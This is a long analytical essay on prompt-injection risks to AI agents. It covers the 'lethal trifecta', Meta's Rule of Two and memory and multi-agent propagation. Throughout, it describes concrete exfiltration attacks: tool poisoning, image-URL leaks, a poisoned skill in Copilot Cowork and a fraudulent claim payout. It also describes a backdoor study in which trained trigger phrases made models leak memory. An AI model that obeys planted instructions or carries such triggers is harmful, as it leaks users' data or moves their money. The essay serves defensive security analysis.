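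## What does the "lethal trifecta" claim, and does the argument hold?

Even while confirmed thefts are rare, anyone who sets up an agent needs a way to tell whether an injection could make it leak data. The best-known test comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), a blog post of 16 June, five days after the EchoLeak disclosure. Willison warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three capabilities:

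- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker

The first of Willison's three "legs" is private data, which is what the attacker wants and often the reason the user connected the tool. The second is untrusted content, which gives the attacker a way in because a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading. The third is external communication, which lets the attacker send the data out. Willison counts every outbound channel, including an image that loads or a link the user clicks. People have good reasons to want each of the three, so a user can combine them without doing anything that looks careless.

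The post listed seventeen cases. Three were only weeks old and involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's connector and GitLab's Duo chatbot. The other fourteen dated back as far as April 2023, when the earliest was found in ChatGPT. The older ones also included Mistral's Le Chat, Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone and OpenAI's early browsing agent, Operator. Willison wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the cases, usually by closing the outbound channel. But ChatGPT's image leak lasted a long time, so "promptly" overstates how quickly OpenAI acted.

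No vendor can fix a set-up that mixes several companies' connectors, so Willison told users to avoid the combination and not to rely on products that promise to catch most injections. By August he was less comfortable with this advice. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he complained that MCP unreasonably leaves a critical security decision to end users.

### Where the idea came from

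Willison's 2023 scenario with two ChatGPT plugins already had all three conditions: a customer database, a stranger's email and a link that sent the data out. At the time he drew a less precise lesson, about how many ways plugins could combine. He proposed showing users the text that reached the model and asking for their approval before the assistant acted.

In April 2025, Willison described two dangerous combinations in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. One was untrusted input together with any tool that can act on the user's behalf. The other, which he called a "toxic combination", was private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. Only the second became the trifecta, so the famous warning is narrower than his original one.

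On 23 May 2025 Willison wrote about Omer Mayraz's attack on GitLab Duo, in which instructions hidden in a public project made the chatbot fetch a private code change and leak it through an image. He listed the three ingredients but did not yet have a name for them. Three days later, writing about the GitHub connector, he called them the lethal trifecta, according to his *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. He used the phrase again in an early June conference talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, and then gave it its own post.

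Willison chose the name "lethal trifecta" because people couldn't guess what it meant. He had hoped that "prompt injection" would remind people of SQL injection, but many had never heard of SQL injection and guessed that the term meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. He hoped that people who heard the new name would wonder what the three things were and look them up.

Browser engineers already used a similar rule. Alex Russell pointed Willison to the security documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Under its "Rule Of 2", which dates from 2019, code may do at most two of three things: handle untrustworthy inputs, use an unsafe programming language, and run with high privilege. Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that does all three, even without evidence that anyone would attack it.

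Chromium's programmers, though, can switch to a safer programming language, which removes the weakness that attackers would exploit. The corresponding weakness in an agent is the language model's inability to separate instructions from data, which no developer can remove.

### Does removing one condition stop the theft?

For data theft by injection, four things have to be true at once:

*theft by injection = private data AND untrusted content AND outbound channel AND compliance*

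Compliance here means the model follows the planted instructions and nothing stops the resulting tool calls. Willison's trifecta is the first three terms, which describe the agent's setup. A developer could remove each of the three in turn.

An agent without private data can still follow a planted instruction and send a request to the attacker's server, but the request contains nothing the attacker couldn't have found alone. If an agent reads only text written by its owner, the attacker has nowhere to plant an instruction. If an agent has private files and reads strangers' mail but has no outbound channel, an injection can make it open and summarize the payroll, but the attacker can't see the summary.

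So this half of the argument holds, however easily injected text can steer the model, provided that the developer has removed the condition. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that held a dummy secret, read a web page and could post data. When Rahman and Kim limited the posting tool to approved destinations, no attack worked, whatever its wording. They point out that this follows from how the tool works, so it is more an illustration than a discovery. The limit also blocked legitimate traffic to other destinations.

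The word "really" matters, because a condition with a small gap in it is still present, as the Teams service on Copilot's allowlist showed.

The argument also covers only theft by injection. An agent can send a file to the wrong person by mistake, with no attacker involved, and a model can already be compromised when it is deployed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an experiment called BACK-REVEAL, in which researchers trained three models to respond to ordinary phrases in a conversation by searching the agent's session memory and putting what they found into an outbound request. The phrases triggered this behavior more than 94 percent of the time. The researchers used made-up user profiles and isolated tools, so nobody lost real data.

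No attacker had to place text in front of these agents to start the leak, so removing untrusted content would not have prevented it, but removing the private data or the outbound channel would have. A developer who can choose which condition to remove has some reason to prefer one of those two, because that also protects against a model that someone has tampered with.

### Are all three conditions enough?

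Three conditions make a theft possible, but the attacker also needs the model to comply. Willison is less careful about this when he warns that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three, though he also notes that models don't behave the same way every time and puts the odds of compliance at "a very good chance".

In Rahman and Kim's test, every agent had the secret, the hostile page and the sending tool, but the attacks' success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how the researchers worded the request. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models running Claude Code in auto mode, and none succeeded.

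Auto mode doesn't remove any of the three conditions, because the agent can still read private code, read strangers' text and reach the internet. Anthropic had made the agent comply much less often on that set of attacks, which is valuable but leaves all three conditions in place. Willison said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a possible way around the defense, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a package that turns out to be malicious. Rehberger's later attack on auto mode worked in a similar way.

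The trifecta therefore shows which agents an injection could steal data from, but not how often one would. Suppose two assistants both meet all three conditions, but one follows half of the instructions planted in its input and the other follows one in 100,000. Willison's test gives the same result for both, although most people would much rather use the second. The test is still useful when designing a system, because a developer can check for an outbound channel in an afternoon, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many companies will lose data this year.

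Willison's list of products has the same limit, because, like Rehberger's month of reports, it includes only attacks that worked.

### Why the conditions are hard to count

A checklist of three yes-or-no questions looks easy to apply, but many tools don't fit neatly under one heading.

An inbox is the plainest example. It holds some of a person's most private information, and anyone with the address can write to it, so an assistant that reads mail already meets two of the three conditions. A single outbound channel is enough to meet the third. The same is true of most messaging. WhatsApp holds private conversations and accepts messages from strangers, so a connector that can also send messages meets all three conditions.

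Text in a company's internal systems can come from outsiders. Many companies link Zendesk, which handles customer support, to Jira, where staff track their work, so a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. In August 2025 the security company Zenity Labs showed that such a ticket could make Cursor search a programmer's code for an access key and send it to an outside website. The programmer had only asked about a ticket in the company's own tracker. Cursor replied that users should limit connectors to trusted content, but this is hard to do when a link set up by another department brings outsiders' text into a trusted system.

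Databases have the same problem, as the Supabase attack showed. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) extends the point to column descriptions, dashboard text and the log lines that an infrastructure agent reads. Visitors to a website can often influence what its logs record, so an agent that investigates an outage may be reading text an attacker wrote. When judging whether to trust a piece of text, it is more useful to ask who could have written it than where the company stores it.

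Even the list of tools can contain an injection, because a model reads each tool's description to learn how to use it, and the tool's author writes that description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) named such attacks "tool poisoning". Willison's simplified version is a tool that adds two numbers but has a third input for a text note. Its description tells the model to fill the note with the contents of a private settings file. The tool returns the correct sum and sends the file's contents to the tool's author, without the agent having opened a web page or email.

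Invariant Labs then combined this with WhatsApp. In its demonstration, a user who has connected WhatsApp to an AI application also installs a connector that offers a fact of the day. The user approves the connector's harmless description, but the connector's owner later replaces it with one that tells the model to send any outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's number, along with recent chat history. The genuine WhatsApp connector supplies both the private data and the outbound channel, and the attacker supplies only text. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the attackers had put a long run of spaces before the stolen history, which pushed it off the edge of the screen.

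The ways an agent can send data out are also easy to miss. An agent that has no tool for sending anything may still show a link, and the Slack attack needed only a click on one. Search tools can also leak data. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram found that the search tool in the note-taking product Notion accepted a full web address as a query. A PDF with hidden text could make Notion's agent put a list of clients and their revenue into an address on the attacker's site and submit it as a search, which would send the data to the attacker.

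People who have connected no accounts may also overlook the private data a chatbot has about them. Chatbots now remember earlier conversations, in which a user may have mentioned their employer, health or home town. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, city and employer from its memory of past chats. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

Memory also makes it harder to tell when an agent meets the conditions. Neelou and colleagues warn that a poisoned attachment from yesterday can affect today's reply without any sign on the screen. A user who checks only what the assistant read today might wrongly conclude that it has seen no untrusted content.

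### Adding up one assistant

Suppose a personal assistant can read the user's mail and calendar but can't send mail or create events. It can also fetch any web page, and its answers can display images from any site.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, read only | Yes | Yes, from anyone who writes to the user | No |
| Calendar, read only | Yes | Yes, through strangers' invitations | No |
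| Web fetch | No | Yes, on any page | Yes, in the address it requests |
| Image display | No | No | Yes, in the image's address |
| **Whole session** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

No single tool meets all three conditions, so a reviewer who checked each tool separately would approve them all. But the tools share one context, so the session meets all three. A planted email could make the assistant look up next week's appointments and request a web address that contains them.

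The obvious response is to take a tool away, but here that doesn't work for any of the four.

| Single change | Conditions that remain | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove mail | All three, because the calendar supplies the same two | Help with mail |
| Remove the calendar | All three, because mail supplies the same two | Help with scheduling |
| Remove web fetch | All three, because images still carry data out | Looking things up |
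| Remove image display | All three, because web fetch still carries data out | Pictures in answers |
| Limit every web address to a fixed list of sites | Private data and untrusted content | Pages and pictures from unlisted sites |

The last change works because it restricts external communication as a whole, not just one tool. The harness would enforce a single allowlist for pages, images and links in the answer. The list has to cover links because an attacker could otherwise get the data when the user clicks one. The listed sites must also not forward data to other sites or publish the assistant's requests.

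The change makes the assistant less useful for ordinary tasks. Suppose a friend emails a link to a restaurant and suggests Thursday. Before the change, the assistant could open the restaurant's page, check the menu and see that the user is free. Afterwards it can still read the email and check the calendar, but it can't open the page unless somebody has added that restaurant to the list, so the user has to open the link in a browser. That is a small inconvenience for one dinner, but the same restriction would make the assistant nearly useless for someone whose job is researching unfamiliar websites.

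Removing either of the other conditions would limit the assistant more. Removing private data would mean giving up both mail and calendar, which would hardly leave a personal assistant. Untrusted content comes in through three of the four tools. Willison reached the same general conclusion and usually recommends cutting the outbound channel, because that does the least damage to the product.

One new permission can change the result. If the user later lets the assistant send mail, the mail tool will meet all three conditions by itself, and a list of approved websites won't stop an injection from making the assistant email the calendar to a stranger.

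### How others took up the idea

The phrase reached a general audience in September 2025, when The Economist used it in two articles within a week. Willison had spoken to the magazine's AI writer, Alex Hern, for the first article. In *Why AI systems might never be secure* (2025), Willison called that article the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication. According to the article, companies were responding to early warnings by shipping tools with all three conditions built in.

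He liked the second article much less. The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* stated the three conditions correctly and warned that ordinary users can create the combination by installing the wrong apps. It recommended that AI companies copy Victorian bridge builders, who built in large safety margins because they could not trust the quality of their iron. For AI this might mean using a stronger model than the job needs, or limiting how much outside material the model reads.

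In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison objected that margins are the wrong approach to security, because an attacker will look for the rare case that gets through. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since a bridge's margins guard against flaws in the iron, not against someone looking for its weakest beam. But the article's measures would still lower the chance that an AI system complies with an injected instruction, and its advice not to give the system more secrets than it needs would limit the damage. Someone who can't give up any of the three conditions would be better off with those margins.

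Security companies quickly adopted the phrase, sometimes to sell the kind of product that Willison distrusts. HiddenLayer's *The Lethal Trifecta and How to Defend Against It* credits Willison and promotes the company's guardrails and "AI firewall" as a way to "neutralize" the combination. Products that inspect text can make an agent less likely to follow injected instructions, but the agent keeps all three capabilities.

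The third condition has also begun to change meaning. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, attributes the term to a Microsoft security analysis of OpenClaw and gives the third condition as the ability to communicate with *and act upon* outside services. It then includes harms such as installing software, whereas Willison's three conditions concern data theft. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* says that the trifecta covers only confidentiality and that other kinds of damage need their own tests.

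The change in definition affects the most widely quoted number on the subject. In June 2026, Neelou and colleagues rated 100 commercial and publicly available agents and found the combination in 98 of them, including every agent in eight of their ten categories. However, their third condition is the ability to execute tools or take outbound action. An agent that runs code in a sealed environment would meet it, even if the agent has no way to send anything out. A chatbot that runs no tools but displays images from any site might not meet it, although it could leak data. The count under Willison's definition could therefore be higher or lower than 98.

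The rating comes from Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services. Its report, *The AI risk quadrant for agents* (2026), says the company built the rating with contributors and reviewers from the industry, and all three lead authors list Adversa AI as an affiliation. The report calls the rating independent, and Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) repeated that description. Some contributors do work elsewhere, including at Cisco and the US standards institute NIST. The agents were chosen to cover the rating's categories and the leading products, so the 98 percent is not an estimate for all agents.

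Neelou and colleagues' headline figure contradicts their explanation of why calmer categories, such as contained conversational bots, score better. They say these categories lack one of the three conditions, but only two of the 100 agents lacked one, and neither was in the conversational category.

The broad finding is still plausible. An agent that can't see the user's data, read anything from outside or communicate would have few customers, and most popular products were built to do all three. The inference from that finding to danger is weaker. Neelou and colleagues write that one hostile document is enough to compromise almost any agent they rated, but they tested no such documents for the rating and acknowledge elsewhere that most injection attacks of this kind come from laboratories. Other vendors repeated the claim with varying care. DTEX's *98% of AI Agents Are Living in the Lethal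 Trifecta* (2026) puts the 98 percent beside Willison's definition, as though the rating had used it. Netskope's *89% of AI Agents Are One Bad Document Away From Being Weaponized* calls the findings preliminary in its text but not in its title. Its 89 percent appears to cover every agent except the 11 percent rated both capable and well defended, so it would include another 33 percent with strong defenses and fewer capabilities.

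Some readers object to the word "lethal". Nobody dies when an assistant leaks a mailbox, and people who worry that advanced AI could kill on a large scale would rather keep the word for that. They are right about its literal meaning, though security specialists have long used such words loosely, and a duller name might not have reached The Economist. The more practical problem is that "lethal" suggests an attack is sure to succeed, so readers can easily mistake a count of agents with the three capabilities for a count of agents that any attacker could steal data from.

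## Which harms fall outside the lethal trifecta?

Willison's three conditions describe how an attacker steals data. An agent that can spend money, change records or delete files can do serious damage without revealing any data, and two later rules are meant to cover such harms.

### A payment with no leak

The security company Blue41 gives the example of an insurer's agent that reads claim documents, approves claims and issues payments. An attacker files a claim document with hidden text that presents the claim as already verified and directs the agent to pay €4,800 to a particular bank account. When the agent processes the claim, it calls the payment tool with the attacker's amount and account number.

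The attacker needed only untrusted content and a tool that moves money. The developer had assumed that the model would use the document only as evidence about a claim, but the model also took the payment amount and account from it. The payment system didn't block the payment because the agent was properly logged in. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorized.

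A real claims agent would probably also see other customers' files and have some way to contact the outside world, so it might meet all three of Willison's conditions anyway. The usual remedy, limiting the agent to approved websites, might keep the files from leaking, but the insurer would still lose the €4,800 because paying claimants is the agent's job.

An insurer could set its payment software to send money only to the account registered with the policy. That would stop an outsider who plants text in someone else's repair invoice, but not a dishonest customer who wants the money in their own account. The insurer therefore also needs a check outside the model that the claim is worth €4,800.

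Security specialists traditionally try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data. Integrity means nobody changes data or triggers actions without authority. Availability means the system works when people need it.

The payout is a failure of integrity, not confidentiality. Deleting a file or altering a record is also an integrity failure, as were some of the attacks on coding agents, such as the one in which GitHub Copilot rewrote its own settings. As an example of an attack on availability, Blue41 imagines a claim that tells the agent to look up every previous claim, one at a time, and to retry whenever a lookup fails. Each lookup adds to the insurer's bill, and after enough of them the lookup service blocks the insurer's account, so genuine customers have to wait.

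Blue41, which sells software that monitors agents for such problems, invented both examples. They are still sound as arguments, because agents have taken each step in the demonstrations described earlier.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025, Meta proposed a rule that covers actions as well as leaks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs", such as email from strangers.
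- B: "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data", which includes source code and the settings of live systems.
- C: "An agent can change state or communicate externally", so deleting a file counts as well as sending one.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants agents to have no more than two of these three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and should at least be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

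Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that has all three properties because it reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

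The rule applies per session because planted text affects an agent through its context, and a new session starts with a fresh context that should contain none of the old text. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session if the order is safe. For example, it might browse the web without access to sensitive data, then open internal systems after the developer's software has permanently turned off its ability to communicate. The reverse order would be dangerous because the agent would be reading strangers' pages with company secrets already in its context and a way to send them out.

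Meta took the idea partly from the trifecta and partly from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* (2019), which says that browser code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In unsafe languages such as C and C++, a small mistake in code that reads a file can let a specially made file corrupt the program's memory. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were obviously memory corruption bugs. A browser has to read files from strangers, so Chromium's programmers usually follow the rule by switching to a safer language or running the code in a sandbox. Some existing code still breaks the rule, and Chromium's first priority is to prevent new violations.

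### Willison's objection

Willison liked Meta's rule "a lot". He agreed that the trifecta covered only data theft, and thought that adding "change state" neatly solved this. He also considered the rule the best practical advice available while nobody had a reliable defense against prompt injection.

Willison soon found a problem with Meta's diagram, which showed A, B and C as overlapping circles and marked each overlap of two as "safe". One of those overlaps was untrustworthy input plus the power to change state, and he pointed out that this pair can cause harm even without private data. Making an exception for it would make "choose two" less simple.

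Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers all sensitive systems, not only private ones. An agent without B can change systems and communicate with them freely, but only if they don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply covers the insurance case. A payment system is plainly sensitive, so the claims agent has all three properties and needs supervision. But the payment tool supplies both B, because it is a sensitive system, and C, because using it changes something. Once a developer connects such a tool, the only property left to remove is untrustworthy input. For damaging actions, then, the rule becomes a choice between strangers' text and the powerful tool.

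Some harm also remains when B is absent. An agent with no private data that reads web pages and posts comments could fill other people's sites with advertising. Meta lists spam, an agent's own mistakes and false statements in its answers among the threats that the rule doesn't address. A false answer can do serious harm if somebody acts on it, as when a claims agent that can only write recommendations tells a busy employee that a fraudulent claim looks fine.

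### The lethal bifecta

In a March 2026 talk, Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, called the combination of untrusted content and the ability to take a sensitive action the "lethal bifecta", according to notes published as *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026). This combination matches the broader of the two warnings that Willison gave in April 2025.

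Bullen thinks Stripe can't keep untrusted content away from its agents, because much of their value comes from reading whatever people give them. Stripe therefore cuts off outside communication to prevent leaks, and has a separate rule that a person must review every sensitive action. As a rule of thumb, Bullen counts an action as sensitive if it changes a live system, sends a message or broadcasts widely.

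To apply this, developers label each tool when they build it, recording whether it changes live systems, how sensitive its data is, and whether it broadcasts information inside the company. The software that runs the agent uses these labels to decide whether to ask a person. The model has no part in that decision, so planted text can't change it. A mislabeled tool gets the wrong treatment, though. A larger gap is that some agents write their own code and contact the company's services directly, without using a labeled tool. In March, Stripe was still working on a way to route that traffic through a checkpoint.

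The three tests give different answers for the same agents:

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two | Lethal bifecta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays claims, sees no private data | Not met | All three, so needs supervision | Met |
| Reads mail and displays images from any site, but can't change anything | Met | All three, so needs supervision | Not met |
| Researches the web in an empty, isolated browser | Not met | A and C only | Not met |
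| Changes live systems, reads only text by trusted staff | Not met | B and C only | Not met |

The second row shows why the bifecta can't replace the trifecta. EchoLeak stole data by loading a picture, which isn't ordinarily considered a sensitive action. Stripe covers this case with its separate rule for leaks. Meta's rule covers both kinds of harm in one test, but developers have to remember that one tool can supply two of the properties.

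The name is also ambiguous. *The Lethal Trifecta*, from the data security vendor Cyera, uses "lethal bifecta" to mean private data plus an outbound channel. An agent with both can leak data by accident, with no attacker or prompt injection involved. For instance, it might post customer records to an outside site when someone asks it to share the numbers with the team.

### What a new session remembers

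An assistant's saved memories can carry planted text into new sessions, which undermines a per-session rule's main assumption that a fresh context removes it. Meta's post does not mention memory.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the false preference might leak every later invoice as well.

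Each session can pass Meta's test on its own. On Monday the assistant reads strangers' mail and private files but can't send anything, so it has only A and B. On Thursday the user asks it to send an invoice, and it reads only the user's own files, so it appears to have only B and C. The attacker's text reaches Thursday's session through the assistant's memory, which nobody counted as untrustworthy input.

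Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They joined office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into sequences and ran each task as a separate session. Each session began with a fresh context plus whatever the agent's memory system retrieved for the new task. The researchers planted text in one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They used 93 sequences, each with 3 to 35 sessions of one kind of work, and tested five open-source memory systems. Another model refined the planted text for each memory system.

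The table gives the share of sequences in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

| Memory system | Original text | Refined text |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% |

The differences come largely from what each system saves and retrieves. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from a session, and about two times in five none of the planted text survived extraction. Graphiti almost always stored the text but often did not retrieve it. An agent that had obeyed the text once could also save a record of doing so. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records might make the instruction look like an established practice.

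With all five systems, the agent obeyed the refined text more often in later tasks than in the session where it first read the text. With Graphiti, it obeyed in 4 percent of first sessions and 9 percent of later tasks. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had refined the text for later tasks, but it means a test that ends with the first session can badly understate the danger.

A fuller memory made the attack less successful. In a harder version that mixed the four kinds of work, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, so the planted text had to compete with everything else for a place in the context. Under Letta the attack never worked again. Under Memora the agent obeyed the planted text in only 5 percent of later tasks, but at least once in 45 percent of sequences.

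The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna, the small one that obeyed most often when Nakibly and Babo replayed attacks from GitHub, and the other three models were also small and fast. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could make assistants running on larger models save a false memory meant to change an agent's later actions. When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 92 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 percent. Once a related task had retrieved such a memory, Claude acted on it 60 percent of the time and the other models 79 to 89 percent. Claude's advantage came mostly from refusing to save the memory.

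The direct fix is to label anything saved from a session that read strangers' text as untrustworthy, and to count it towards A in every later session. An assistant that reads email daily would soon have an almost entirely untrustworthy memory, and would then need supervision for any sensitive action. A developer could instead save nothing from such sessions, but the assistant would then forget much of what its user deals with. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes the same conflict, in which saving and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

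### Agents that read one another's text

A planted instruction can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose a company has one agent that reads support messages and writes summaries, and a second that reads the summaries and can issue refunds. Judged separately, both pass Meta's test, because the first can't access anything sensitive and the second never reads a customer's message. But if a planted instruction survives in the summary, the second agent still reads it, in a message from another of the company's agents.

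*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested such attacks on a six-agent system. Attacks sent in messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time. Attacks that spread from one compromised agent through the system succeeded 28 percent of the time and did the most damage when they worked. These figures come from one test system, so they are weak evidence of how often other designs would fail.

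Assistants that never contact each other can still pass on an injection through their users' documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had a personal assistant with its own private memory. One assistant read a poisoned document, saved the instructions, and later included them in something it wrote for its user. Another person's assistant then read that document. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants, in chains of up to eight steps. The main version relied on the assistants contacting the attacker's server, so strict control of outgoing traffic would have removed that mechanism. Without the server, the instructions degraded at each step as assistants summarized and reworded them.

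A company could apply the Rule of Two to a whole group of agents and distrust every message from an agent that has read text from strangers. This works while the company runs all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that each organization loses control over the whole system once its agents deal with those of other organizations. A firm that receives an order from a supplier's agent can't check what that agent has read, so the cautious choice is to treat the order like an email from a stranger.

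### Do the rules leave room for useful agents?

Many products that people want have all three of Meta's properties. An insurance claims agent, for example, always handles claims from outsiders, and it can do only part of the job if it can't see the policy or pay the claim. Meta concedes that some uses people want won't fit its rule, such as a background process where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

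Neither Meta nor Bullen would ban such an agent, since both allow sensitive actions that a person has checked. But if an insurer got 1,000 claims a day and a person needed three minutes to review each payment, the reviews would take 50 hours a day, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The insurer could let the payment software approve claims below €200 automatically and send the rest to a person. If 80 percent of claims fall below that limit, reviewing the rest takes 10 hours. An attacker could use one planted instruction to steal less than €200 without a person seeing it. The software would also need a daily limit on automatic payments, because an attacker can file many small claims. It is debatable whether this satisfies Meta's rule, since nothing checks whether a small claim is genuine, but it limits the possible loss to an amount the insurer has chosen.

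Stripe uses a similar compromise for actions that can be undone. The agent carries them out at once, and a person can reverse them later. Other requests wait in a queue while the agent does other work. This suits a change to an internal record but not a bank transfer to a criminal, who will probably have moved the money by the time anyone looks.

Both rules depend on what a company calls sensitive, and Bullen said that Stripe's rule depends heavily on that word. A narrow definition lets the agent do harm that nobody thought to list, while one that covers every message and edit makes people approve so much that the agent is hardly worth having.

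Some vendors already sell agents that break Meta's rule as most people would read it, including Claude Code in auto mode. Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's team joking that the company's post about the 720 failed attacks should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Meta intended its rule to last only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, so Anthropic could argue that its agent no longer needs the rule, though Rehberger's later attack on auto mode is evidence against that.

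## How do designers stop an agent from sending data out?

Willison usually advises cutting off the agent's outbound channel. This is normally the easiest condition to remove, because most tasks need only a few outside destinations. An assistant that summarizes contracts has to read contracts, including those from strangers, but it doesn't need to contact a server its owner doesn't know.

### A fixed rule and a model's judgment

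A developer can try to prevent leaks by training the model to refuse, or by having a second model inspect each request. Both methods depend on a judgment about what a request means, which a well-written injection is designed to sway. A developer can instead set a rule in the harness or the network, such as code that drops any request to a web address that isn't on an approved list, regardless of how the injection is worded.

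Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt and got them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included one that read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The request gave little sign of an attack because it came from Claude's own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have stopped the theft, such as a network rule that blocks the request whatever its purpose.

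OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing an agent with an employee who hands out refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the employee now and then, so software caps the refunds. The paper adds that filters for incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. In its example, an email about a company restructuring told ChatGPT to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The email worked half the time in tests.

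A fixed rule strict enough to stop every leak will also block some requests that people want, so designers have to choose which ones to block. For example, someone in London who asks ChatGPT to find a used car may get a link to a search that already includes the city. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* explains, opening the link helps the user but also tells the car site where they live. Code that checks web addresses can't determine whether the user minds sharing that.

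### Pictures, previews and messages to oneself

After the chatbot leaks of 2023, vendors began to stop their web pages from loading images from unknown hosts, but not all of them did. In November 2025 a researcher reported that Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, could leak data through images, and Google called this intended behavior, according to Willison. Antigravity still displayed images in its chat the following June. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) combined that feature with the agent's access to web pages and to environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep passwords. They hid their instructions to the agent in a web page's title.

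Blocking images works only where the developer controls how the agent's messages are displayed. Many people talk to OpenClaw and similar agents through Telegram or Slack, whose automatic link previews can leak data without a click. PromptArmor warned in February 2026 that OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed by default.

Microsoft ran into a similar problem with Copilot Cowork. The agent normally asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message, but it skipped this step when the recipient was its own user. Although those messages didn't go to a stranger, opening one could leak files.

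PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how that assumption failed. A user finds a skill online, which is a file of instructions for a particular task, and uploads it. Five of its 81 lines are an injection. When the user asks for a recap of the week, the agent collects links that let anyone download recent files without logging in. It puts the links into image addresses on the attacker's site and posts them to the user in Teams. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images and so sends the links to the attacker, who can then download the files.

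The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two models that Copilot Cowork chose between, leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly. Users could not require approval for messages to themselves. Administrators could stop downloads from SharePoint, but staff could then view the affected files only in a browser, without printing them or opening them in Word or Excel. A rule about images in Teams and Outlook messages written by the agent would presumably have disrupted staff much less.

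### Cutting off the network

A coding agent can run almost any program, and most programs can contact the internet, so a list of forbidden programs will always miss some. Designers therefore run the agent's commands in a sandbox and control the sandbox's network connection. In the sandbox that Anthropic built for Claude Code, the operating system lets commands read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks their network access by default. The agent rarely needs to ask permission within those limits, so the sandbox also made the product more convenient, cutting permission prompts by 84 percent.

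A sandbox controls only the programs inside it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, web search and web fetch don't go through the sandbox's network controls, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. Anthropic documents this, but a company that locks down the sandbox could easily believe it had blocked every way to send data out.

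Isolation also makes an agent harder for defenders to monitor. Claude Cowork originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and still runs its code there. Companies' security software can't monitor what the agent does inside it. Administrators can collect activity logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Few agents can work without network access. A coding agent has to download packages, and a product built on Claude has to reach Anthropic's servers. Designers usually compromise with an allowlist, which limits the agent to approved destinations.

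### When the permitted destination leaks

An allowlist assumes that data sent to a listed address stays out of an attacker's hands. That has failed in several ways.

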